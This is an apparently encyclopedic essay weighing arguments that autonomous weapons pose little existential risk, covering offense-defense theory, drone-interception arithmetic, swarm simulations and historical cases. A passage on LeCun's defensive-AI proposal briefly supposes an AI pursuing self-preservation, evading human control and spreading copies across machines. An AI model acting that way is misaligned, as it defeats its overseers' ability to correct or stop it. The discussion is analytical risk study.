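# Killer robots and existential risk: the arguments from countermeasures and from the missing killer instinct

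## The argument and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Newspapers and campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". Governments have argued over them for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Turkish news channel A News reported that the members agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to continue talks for another two years.

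Most of the debate about killer robots concerns legal and ethical questions, such as whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier and who is responsible when it can't. A smaller part concerns whether these weapons could end humanity. Some writers think this danger is slight because armies will find defenses against military AI about as strong as the weapons themselves, and because machines never evolved a drive to kill or dominate.

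The public campaign began in 2013 with the launch of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, according to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the time *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) criticized the letter line by line, it had been signed by more than 3,700 researchers and over 20,000 other people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

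The letter predicted such weapons within "years, not decades". It warned of an arms race that would make them as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs, and described them as ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group. These harms fall far short of extinction. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* connected a different letter with machines wiping out humankind, one on AI safety in general that the institute had issued in January 2015. The two letters are easy to confuse, especially since a 2017 short film, *Slaughterbots*, gave the weapons campaign its own apocalyptic images.

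### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive: a weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Groups such as Human Rights Watch have generally adopted similar definitions, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) noted in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. When the department revised the directive in 2023, its only change to this wording was to drop "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The wording may change again, because in June 2026 President Trump gave the department ninety days to update the directive, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. Soon afterwards, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the term still has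 no settled meaning.

The clearest existing example is the close-in weapon system, a gun that has been a warship's last defense against missiles and aircraft for decades. Ordinarily a sailor identifies the threat and fires. If more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches the gun to automatic mode, and the computer picks the targets and shoots, though the operator can still override it. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the US Navy's version, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in this mode can detect, track, evaluate and fire with no human intervention.

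Navies want the automatic mode mainly to counter saturation attacks, which use more weapons than the defense can engage at once. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to intercept saturation attacks on crewed bases and vessels, but not to select people as targets.

The category of autonomous weapons is wide and includes some that nobody considers an existential risk, such as the Phalanx. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, the engineer Robert Marks (2020) points out that even a buried land mine fits the definition, since no person decides when it goes off. Horowitz adds that if homing torpedoes and missiles "select" their targets, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. You can therefore learn little about a weapon's danger from the label alone. The number of weapons, their range and what they attack matter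 more.

A remotely piloted drone is not a killer robot, because the pilot chooses the target and decides to fire. The two can look the same, as in Horowitz's example of an imagined drone that looks like the American MQ-9 Reaper but has software that lets it hunt for particular people and fire on them by itself.

Some existing weapons are already close to being autonomous. When Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Just Security also describes the Altius drones made by the American firm Anduril, which can fly a whole mission alone, although their operators have a person approve each attack. A change of policy would turn them into autonomous weapons without any change to the hardware.

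The term also leaves out AI that only advises commanders, for instance by sorting intelligence or proposing targets for an officer to approve. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official who said in June 2026 that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". The same article reports that the US military's revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The most autonomous system Horowitz describes is a planning system that, once a person switched it on, could decide whether to attack, plan the operation and direct the forces. He found no such system in 2016, even in research, but thought this kind of military AI was the most directly connected to the existential worries that Hawking and others had raised.

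### Extinction and global catastrophe

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe is far smaller. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, put the threshold at one million deaths across at least several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They concede that any threshold is contestable. Theirs falls within the range given earlier by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who held that 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe but ten million would.

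A global catastrophe here means at least a million deaths spread across several regions, a little over seven times the toll in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed at least 140,000 people. Extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, over eight thousand times that threshold. A weapon that killed a million people a day would need about twenty-two years to kill everyone. A weapon could therefore far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe without coming close to causing extinction.

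Counting deaths addresses only half of the definition, though. Humanity could also permanently lose its prospects while most people stayed alive, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove.

### The premises and who holds them

The case for thinking the existential threat small runs like this:

1. AI weapons will soon meet countermeasures of comparable strength.
2. Those countermeasures will keep the damage that the weapons can do far below extinction.
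3. Machines have no drive to kill, so they add no hostility of their own.
4. Hence the existential threat from autonomous weapons is small.

A countermeasure is anything that reduces a weapon's effect, from jamming and interceptors to nets and shelters. The expectation that countermeasures will come is the most popular part of the argument. Marks recounts how radar countered the airplane and stealth then countered radar, and he quotes Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomy: "Every military technology has a countermeasure". A commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* goes further and argues that countering small killer drones requires no technology more complicated than the drones themselves. But Marks also imagines nuclear-armed underwater drones loitering in deep water, almost undetectable, and says that patrols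 would help but that "a more effective answer is not available". He is sure that new technology will supply one, but this is a forecast, and the argument relies on others like it.

The claim that the damage will stay far below extinction also has support, but mostly for other reasons. Maas and colleagues report that the risk researcher Alexey Turchin thinks drone swarms would probably never become an existential risk, even if drones became extremely cheap and defenses lagged behind. They themselves doubt that autonomous weapons will reach even the million-death threshold in the near term, because the weapons are costly, production is limited and states already own more destructive weapons. These reasons don't depend on countermeasures, so a reader can accept their estimate without accepting the argument from countermeasures.

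Comparable countermeasures would also not necessarily limit the damage. The two sides in the Second World War fielded weapons of roughly comparable strength, and tens of millions of people died. A defense limits deaths only if it protects the people under attack in time, and parity between armies doesn't guarantee that protection.

Writers who deny that machines have a killer instinct, meaning an evolved drive to fight, kill or dominate, give different reasons. Marks holds that computer programs follow their instructions "and nothing more". Ganascia and colleagues object to the phrase "killer robot" because, they argue, it makes no sense at the present stage of the science to say that a machine intends to kill. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in a 2019 essay that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence. Their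 claim could hold even if Marks's failed, since a future system might do much more than follow explicit instructions and still have nothing like an animal's urge to dominate.

Few authors hold all of these views. Marks comes closest, but he wrote to persuade Americans to build the weapons, not to estimate the odds of extinction. The conclusion has circulated mostly as an attitude rather than a detailed argument. The Future of Life Institute essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* reports a strong impression that parts of the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, are skeptical about the importance of autonomous weapons. Its author adds that he has not seen the skeptical argument made in any detail or in writing. Some written pieces come close. *On AI weapons* (kbog, 2019), for example, concludes that there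 is no compelling reason to oppose the weapons for now, but it weighs all their advantages and disadvantages, not only the risk of extinction.

### Four routes to disaster

People fear different things about autonomous weapons, which might lead to disaster in at least four ways. Anyone who concludes that the existential threat is small has to rule out every one of them.

The most obvious possibility is that people deliberately use the weapons to kill on a vast scale. A government or a terrorist group might launch a large number of drones, either as a swarm, in which the drones coordinate with one another, or as a mass attack without coordination. The machines need no hostility of their own, because the people who launch them already intend to kill. The outcome depends on the number of drones and the countermeasures against them. Maas and colleagues find it unlikely that any terrorist group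 could scale such an attack up to the global level, and they think it would be hard to prepare one undetected. They are less sure about two cases that they consider under-explored: the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression inside a country, and drones that carry chemical, biological or radiological agents. If a drone carries a pathogen, the death toll depends on the pathogen and is no longer limited by the number of drones.

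In the film version, the machines themselves act against people. This is the only one of the four that the argument from the missing killer instinct directly applies to, and even here the argument settles less than it seems to. Marks himself supplies a counterexample. German submarines in the Second World War fired torpedoes that steered toward engine noise, and such a torpedo could detect the submarine that had launched it, turn around and blow it up. The torpedo had no hostility; it did what its designers had built it to do, in a situation they had failed to foresee.

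Researchers who study advanced AI worry about a more general version of the problem. A system may pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, because they help with almost any final aim, and people may be in the way. If they are right, a machine could be dangerous without any evolved urge to dominate.

A third possibility is permanent rule by whoever commands the machines. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey them, but a government with enough autonomous weapons might not. The 2015 letter raises something like this when it mentions subduing populations. kbog sees no good reason to oppose the weapons but still thinks the issue that deserves attention is who controls them in a domestic power struggle. The argument from countermeasures looks weak here because it describes rival armies answering each other's inventions, whereas a population facing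 its own government may have no jammers or interceptors. The ceiling on deaths doesn't rule out this risk either, because a tyranny could destroy humanity's prospects while killing comparatively few people.

The weapons might also start or widen a war that turns nuclear. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the attacker's casualties in an offensive war and so makes the war politically easier to wage. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* likewise says the weapons may raise the risk of war between great powers and weaken nuclear stability. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum, identifies the threat as war between people rather than an evil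 machine.

This route weakens the argument as it stands the most, because a war that began with drones could destroy more than the drones themselves can. Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe by themselves any time soon, but they see a significantly higher potential for one where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons. Much of that danger comes from AI in and around nuclear forces, including AI that doesn't fire anything and so isn't an autonomous weapon.

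### Why the conclusion leaves restriction open

Even if someone closed all four routes, governments would still have to decide whether to restrict the weapons. States already restrict many weapons that could never threaten the species, and the CCW has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Two organizations hold positions on autonomous weapons that could be right even if the chance of extinction were zero. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the weapons' effects are hard to predict and limit, which makes it hard to protect civilians as the law requires. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

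The inference also fails in the other direction. Someone could take the existential threat seriously and still oppose a treaty, because they expect the worst governments to ignore it while the others disarm. Marks takes this view of treaties, which he thinks are useful only "among the honorable". Whether he is right depends on how well earlier weapons treaties have worked, which has little to do with the strength of countermeasures or the psychology of machines.

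## Why theory expects defenses to catch up, and where it does not

The prediction that countermeasures will match AI weapons is a claim about the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. International relations scholars have studied this balance for decades, mostly to explain when states go to war or start arms races. Their work partly supports the prediction. In some kinds of conflict, more spending on both sides helps the attacker at first but the defender in the end. In other kinds, the defender may never catch up. Nobody knows yet which kind drone warfare is.

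### The balance as a cost ratio

The theory goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, call foundational. Jervis asked how much a state has to spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it costs less than a dollar, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbors much, and arms races tend to settle down. If it costs more, every state has reason to fear the others and perhaps to attack first. Jervis also counted the advantage of striking first as part of the balance. Most later writers treat that advantage separately, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave it out, so a finding that defense is cheap doesn't mean a surprise attack would fail.

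*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million worth of forces to beat a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the defender has a large advantage.

Critics object that nobody can measure this ratio apart from the skill of the armies, the terrain and the attacker's aims. Many people credited the coalition's easy victory over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War to its technology, but the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that the main cause was the gap in skill between the two armies, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of his book *Military Power*. If he's right, the same weapons would have produced a different ratio if the armies' skills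 had been different. Terrain raises a similar problem, so Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks about the balance of technological, geographical and human factors together.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that the critics exaggerate how hard the measurement is. That may be true for skill and terrain, which an analyst can try to hold constant. The attacker's aims are harder to deal with, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Lohn (2025) goes further in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubting that a single balance can, or even should, be defined, because people use the term for the likelihood of war, the cost of fighting, the extent of damage and several other things.

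The traditional theory is about taking territory, where defenders usually do well. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through, partly because advancing troops are exposed and dug-in troops are not. An attacker who only wants to kill people doesn't have to advance, hold ground or defeat an army, so the three-to-one rule gives little reason to expect that a city could withstand a drone attack.

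### Why more spending can help the attacker first and the defender later

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a ratio of 3 to 1 can change with the amount both sides spend, so it isn't a fixed fact about a technology. They treat the attacker's expected success as a function, F(A, D), of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. Then they increase A and D in the same proportion and see whether F rises or falls.

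Their simplest example is a defender who builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is worth little, because the attacker can walk around it. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line was something like half a wall in 1940. This chain of fortifications ran along part of the eastern border but didn't cover the border with Belgium, apparently in large part because of the cost, and the German invasion exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

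Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a ground invasion. The front has several points where the attacker might break through. The defender can't tell which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly across them. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker sends that maximum to as many points as it can. In the version they plot, the front has ten points, and the attacker must outnumber the defenders by more than 2 to 1 wherever it tries to break through.

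Putting small numbers into their formula shows how the outcome changes with scale, even when both sides have equal forces. One unit is the most troops that can fight at one point. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one of them, loses 0.2 units in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't bring more than one unit to any of them.

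The same thing happens in their model of hacking. An attacker and a defender both search a program for unknown flaws, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses. Suppose the program has ten flaws and the two sides search independently with equal effort. If each finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none, because the defender can fix them all.

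Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they give conditions that guarantee it. The attacker must be able to find gaps in the defense while both sides are weak. A defender who fully covers a point must nearly always win there, and enough investment must allow the defender to cover every point. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. When these conditions hold, theory gives a reason to expect defenses to catch up.

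The condition about covering every point is the hardest to meet. In the invasion model, the troops needed to close the line grow in proportion to the number of points, so if ten points take five units, a thousand take five hundred. A navy has a limited number of ships to protect, and an army may have one front, but a government protecting its whole population from small drones has to cover every street. If it can't afford to, it may stay in the phase where extra spending on both sides favors the attacker.

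### Missiles, drones and the arithmetic of saturation

Missile defense probably fails this condition even for a single ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptor missiles at incoming missiles. To cover every possible path to the ship, it would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but interceptors fired that densely would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. Without such a wall, some incoming missiles always get past. The expected number of hits, in a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, is

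Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it aims at, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If both sides double their missiles, D/A stays the same and so does the share that gets through. But A has doubled, so the number of hits doubles too. No amount of matched spending turns this around.

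For example, suppose 100 drones attack a target with 80 interceptors, each of which can fire once and hits 90% of the time. If the defender aims each interceptor at a different drone, the interceptors destroy 72 drones on average and 28 get through. If the attacker sends 200 drones and the defender buys 160 interceptors, an average of 56 get through.

| Attacking drones | Interceptors | Drones that get through, on average | Share that gets through |
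|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 28 | 28% |
| 200 | 160 | 56 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 280 | 28% |
| 100 | 150 | 5.5 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 300 | 11 | 5.5% |

With 150 interceptors against 100 drones, the defender can aim two interceptors at each of 50 drones and one at each of the rest. On average, 0.5 drones survive from the first group and 5 from the second, for a total of 5.5. Having more interceptors than drones helps a lot, but the number of drones that get through still doubles when both sides double. To keep that number at the earlier 28 against 200 drones, the defender would need about 191 interceptors, 2.4 times as many as in that case, while the attacker has only doubled its drones.

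Whether this doubling matters depends on the target. If ten hits sink a ship, the crew is no better off when 28 drones get through than when 56 do. But in an attack on a population, twice as many drones getting through could mean roughly twice as many deaths. If countermeasures were of comparable strength, meaning they grew as fast as the weapons, the share of drones that get through would stay the same, and the death toll would still rise with the size of the attack.

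The illustration is crude because it has only one wave of drones and a defender who never reloads, learns or hides. A gun that fires thousands of rounds doesn't behave like a single-shot interceptor, and a shelter protects people without shooting anything down. Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model also has only one round of attack. They suspect that more rounds of attack wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they hadn't explored this in depth.

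Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defending a target with drones than with missiles. A defensive drone can hover, coordinate closely with other drones and take on several attackers one after another, so a defender might be able to fill the airspace around a target. If so, larger swarms on both sides would help the attacker first and the defender later, as in the invasion model. They call this outcome "plausible but far from certain", and note that their result matters less if guns or weapons that cover a whole area turn out to be the main defense against swarms.

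### What simulated swarms add

Simulations since then suggest that a defender with equal numbers and weapons may still lose. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated a swarm attacking a valuable target while a defending swarm flies out to meet it. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy, and its chance of a kill falls with distance. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers spread out, flew around the defenders and destroyed all of them, and then the target. Their only advantage was a rule to steer away from nearby defenders.

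Clark and colleagues then varied the numbers and the weapons and looked for a formula to predict the outcome. The share of attackers that survived depended on the ratio of defenders to what they call the effective number of attackers, which is proportional to the actual number but also depends on the weapons. As with missiles, doubling both swarms leaves the share of survivors the same. But the formula is more encouraging for the defender than the missile formula, because when the defenders sufficiently outnumber the effective attackers, the share falls to about zero, and almost no attackers survive even if both swarms double.

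The number of drones also mattered more than their rate of fire. Doubling each defender's rate of fire helped only about as much as having 50% more defenders. Against 50 attackers, the formula gives a little over 80 defenders if both sides have identical weapons with a fairly long range, and about 100 if the defenders fire twice as fast but reach only two-thirds as far.

The range of the defenders' weapons had the largest effect. Below a critical range, the effective number of attackers rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Clark and colleagues think this range is probably related to the distance at which the attackers swerve away, since a defender that can't shoot that far rarely gets a good shot. The finding comes from one scenario with simple rules of flight, and nobody has validated it on real drones, so the factor of 10 to 100 is a poor guide to actual weapons. It does show that a defender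 could match the attacker's numbers and budget and still lose badly because its weapons' range is slightly too short.

A city is harder to protect than a single target, because the defender must choose which parts to cover. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) represents a city as a network of places of differing value, over which both sides fly drones. The defender chooses a partly random strategy, and the attacker picks the best response to it. A defending drone that reaches the same place as an attacking drone destroys it. Mutzari and colleagues developed an algorithm for positioning the defending drones, which did better on maps of 80 real cities than simpler rules based on earlier work.

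Mutzari and colleagues assume that the defender knows how many drones are coming, how much they carry and how long their batteries last, which a real city probably wouldn't. But they also assume that the defender learns where an attacking drone is only after its first strike, when a drone that carries one bomb has already done all the damage it can. So they aim to minimize the damage, not to prevent it entirely. They also explain that cities can't rely on jamming, because cutting the radio link doesn't stop a drone that needs no pilot, GPS jamming doesn't stop one that navigates by sight, and both can disrupt civilian services such as mobile phones.

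### Which uses of autonomy help attackers and which help defenders

In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn considers uses of autonomy beyond attack drones and finds that most uses in service so far, such as land mines and the automatic guns on warships, are defensive, at least in the narrow sense. But the same guns can also protect an invading force, so a defensive weapon may serve an offensive war.

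Some newer uses clearly favor the attacker. Armies are developing swarms of cheap drones to overwhelm an enemy's air defenses so that expensive crewed aircraft could follow safely. Self-driving vehicles could supply an advance, although a convoy without people might respond badly to an ambush. Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Kallenborn thinks autonomy may make wars easier to start.

The most serious case Kallenborn describes is a threat to nuclear deterrence rather than a direct attack on people, and countermeasures against drones would do nothing about it. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because an enemy can't find them and so can't prevent retaliation. A large network of underwater sensors, uncrewed vessels and aircraft might find them all, which would favor whoever struck first. Kallenborn considers the reality more complicated, because the attacker would have to process data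 from a huge network and then destroy every submarine. Even so, he notes that any meaningful risk to nuclear stability would have outsized effects around the world.

He finds two main advantages for defenders. Defensive weapons should be cheaper, because they don't need to move and can be built for a battlefield the defender already knows. Defenders can also change the surroundings to confuse an attacker's machines, much as researchers have misled self-driving cars by putting stickers on stop signs. His example of unreliable machinery is the Uran-9, an uncrewed Russian combat vehicle. In Syria, it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it moved.

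Neither advantage protects civilians as well as it protects armies. Cheap fixed weapons only help where someone has installed them, and most places where people live have none. Unreliable software is a serious problem for an army that needs to tell a tank from a bus, but a much smaller one for an attacker who doesn't care which they hit. The Uran-9 is weak evidence about autonomy, since some of its trouble came from a remote control with a much shorter range than expected. Kallenborn thinks the overall effect depends on which uses prove most important, how reliable the machines become and who can afford them.

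### LeCun's proposal for a defensive AI

Yann LeCun applied the argument from countermeasures to AI itself in a 2016 Facebook post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He suggested that if someone built a malevolent AGI, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. With equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it would devote all its resources to the fight, while the AGI would have to use some of its own to take over the world. He compared the narrow AI to a $30 toy that beats most people at chess but can do nothing else.

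LeCun put the whole post between mock computer tags that read "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He took the label to cover only the proposed defense, not LeCun's general skepticism about the danger, so he did not respond to the proposal. Although it would be unfair to treat a joke as LeCun's considered plan, the idea is worth testing because it makes explicit several assumptions that are usually unstated in serious versions of the argument.

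LeCun himself states one of these assumptions, that both systems have the same computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to think the defender might do even better. Training an AI system to a given level gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities spread to more people. But the biggest investors usually have those abilities first and can build defenses before they spread. A large company or a government might have far more resources than a criminal group with a weaker system.

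The advantage disappears if the hostile system comes from one of the biggest investors. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control, to appear first in those systems. The defender would then face one of the most capable AIs and couldn't count on having equal computing power. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor the attacker so strongly that even a better AI couldn't provide a defense. A hostile system could release a pathogen without having to defeat another AI.

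The defender also has to notice the threat in time. LeCun imagines an AGI built to be malevolent, which suggests that its hostility would be obvious. Muehlhauser answers that the researchers who worry about AI have instrumental goals in mind, not malevolence. A system pursuing such goals might look useful until the damage was well advanced, and even a very good defensive AI could be too late if people switched it on only then.

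The defender also has to find its target. A chess program sees the whole board, knows the rules and starts with the same pieces as its opponent, but an AGI with internet access might have copies on many machines, and the defender couldn't be sure it had found them all. The AGI might also act through money, persuasion or stolen passwords. A system able to counter all of these would need knowledge almost as broad as the AGI's, so it would no longer be narrow, and people would have to trust a second powerful AI to stop the first.

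LeCun's argument about divided attention has a similar weakness. He says the AGI must devote part of its resources to taking over the world, but it could postpone that until it had dealt with the defender. The people on the defender's side would still need computing power for hospitals, banks and other uses. The proposal works best against a hostile system that is weak, easy to detect and in a hurry.

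### What would break parity

Similar conditions could upset an even contest between attackers and defenders, whether they use drones, missiles or AI systems. Surprise is the most familiar of these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their invasion model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread its troops over many possible beaches. The Allies took heavier casualties but still broke through because they were much stronger than the defenders at the places they had chosen.

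Software has the same asymmetry. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose the victim, the time and the goal. Defenders control the design of their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and outnumber attackers. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense.

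Speed could give attackers an advantage even if defenders eventually found a countermeasure to every weapon. If an attack takes an hour and the countermeasure takes a year to develop, the countermeasure can only help against the next attack. That delay may be acceptable in ordinary wars, since countries often survive early defeats and adapt, but nobody would be left to adapt after an extinction. However, a weapon would have to be extraordinarily destructive to kill everyone before the defense caught up, and slower killing would give people more time to respond.

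An attacker can also avoid the defended targets. An army may protect its bases and capital well but leave thousands of small towns with no protection against drones. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination and planning than a comprehensive defense. They expect this gap to widen as the number of weak points grows, although they say AI can favor offense in one field and defense in another. Their claim is a general argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the invasion model, where a longer front needs more troops.

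Differences in wealth make this worse. Two rich states might keep up with each other's weapons for decades, while a poor country next to one of them could afford neither the weapons nor the defenses. Most of the people who might be attacked would then lack the "comparable strength" that the leading powers have. Cheap defenses would reduce the problem, and Kallenborn gives some reason to expect them. But cheap weapons would help the attacker in the same way, so the important comparison is between the cost of protecting each person and the cost of threatening them.

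War could be very destructive even if offense and defense stayed fairly balanced. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how many weapons to build and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. The states do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter each other and any war they fight is large. The model measures how well off the states are and doesn't estimate the chance of extinction. But if the model is right, better countermeasures could make things worse before they make them better, by turning short wars into long ones.

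## How countermeasures have fared in past wars and in the drone wars of the 2020s

Armies have eventually found countermeasures to most new weapons, but some took decades, and nobody has found a good one against nuclear missiles. In Ukraine, both armies keep changing their drones, and defences against them have caught up more than once and then fallen behind again.

### Six centuries of war deaths

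*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023), a blog post, makes the broadest historical case for expecting defenses to keep up. It argues that even technological revolutions have hardly changed the balance between offense and defense. Its main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. People died in war at about the same rate in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

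Tabarrok also points to computing and genome sequencing. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks still don't endanger a large share of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier may not change the balance of power much.

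*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to that essay, objects that deaths don't measure the balance. When defense is strong, wars may be rarer but last longer, as the First World War did, so the death rate can stay level while the balance shifts a great deal. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, gives examples of such shifts: cannons ended the safety of castles, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks then helped attackers. NDU Press (2021) also describes a constantly shifting balance, but attributes the shifts to social, economic and political changes as well as technology.

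The reply's author also argues that a brief advantage can be enough. Many states have destroyed or absorbed their neighbors, and it didn't help the losers when the winner's advantage later faded. The author also sees a worrying trend in the same graph. Before 1600, no war killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but since then several wars per century have. A commenter answered that wars in the 1600s were just as destructive for the countries that fought them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely changed the world figure. If that's right, the world figure rose because more countries fought at once, not because weapons had improved faster than defenses.

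Extinction is far outside this range on either reading, since even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the world's population. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that no such graph could include an extinction, because nobody would be left to draw it. Another commenter, gwern, notes that a full-scale nuclear war is missing from the graph for the same reason, and that fewer than ten states have ever been able to consider building the most destructive nuclear weapons. Their restraint so far is weak evidence because there are so few of them.

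Tabarrok's graph is decent evidence that an ordinary new weapon won't permanently multiply war deaths, but weak evidence about a weapon that would only have to work once. His explanation doesn't cover that case either, since someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered germ has nothing to defend.

### Do threats pay for their own defenses?

A related claim is that the balance tends to return to equilibrium, because people spend more on defense when more is at stake. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any defense that cost less than the carriers it saved. Similarly, when accurate rifles let assassins fire at a president from half a kilometer away, bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

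This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first successful attacks with a new weapon. But the argument assumes that somebody can build a defense for less than the target is worth, and that whoever is under threat can pay for it. A government can easily pay to protect a president or an aircraft carrier, but a small town may not be able to pay for its own defense.

The balance also doesn't always return to where it was. In the Second World War, teams of experts could break an enemy's encryption. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* points out that today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. This shift toward the defender has lasted for decades, which suggests that a lasting shift toward the attacker is possible too, although it doesn't make one likely for drones.

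### The bomber and the missile

In November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Defenders then had little warning of an air raid, and their fighters often couldn't reach the bombers in time. In 1935, British engineers showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and it took about five years to turn that experiment into a working countermeasure. By the summer of 1940, Britain had a chain of radar stations, which let controllers send fighters to meet German bombers instead of keeping them on patrol.

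Radar helped Britain win the air battle but didn't protect its cities well. The Germans switched to bombing at night, when British fighters could rarely find them, and killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941. Germany later had radar, fighters and thousands of anti-aircraft guns, which inflicted heavy losses on Allied bombers, but the bombing still killed several hundred thousand German civilians.

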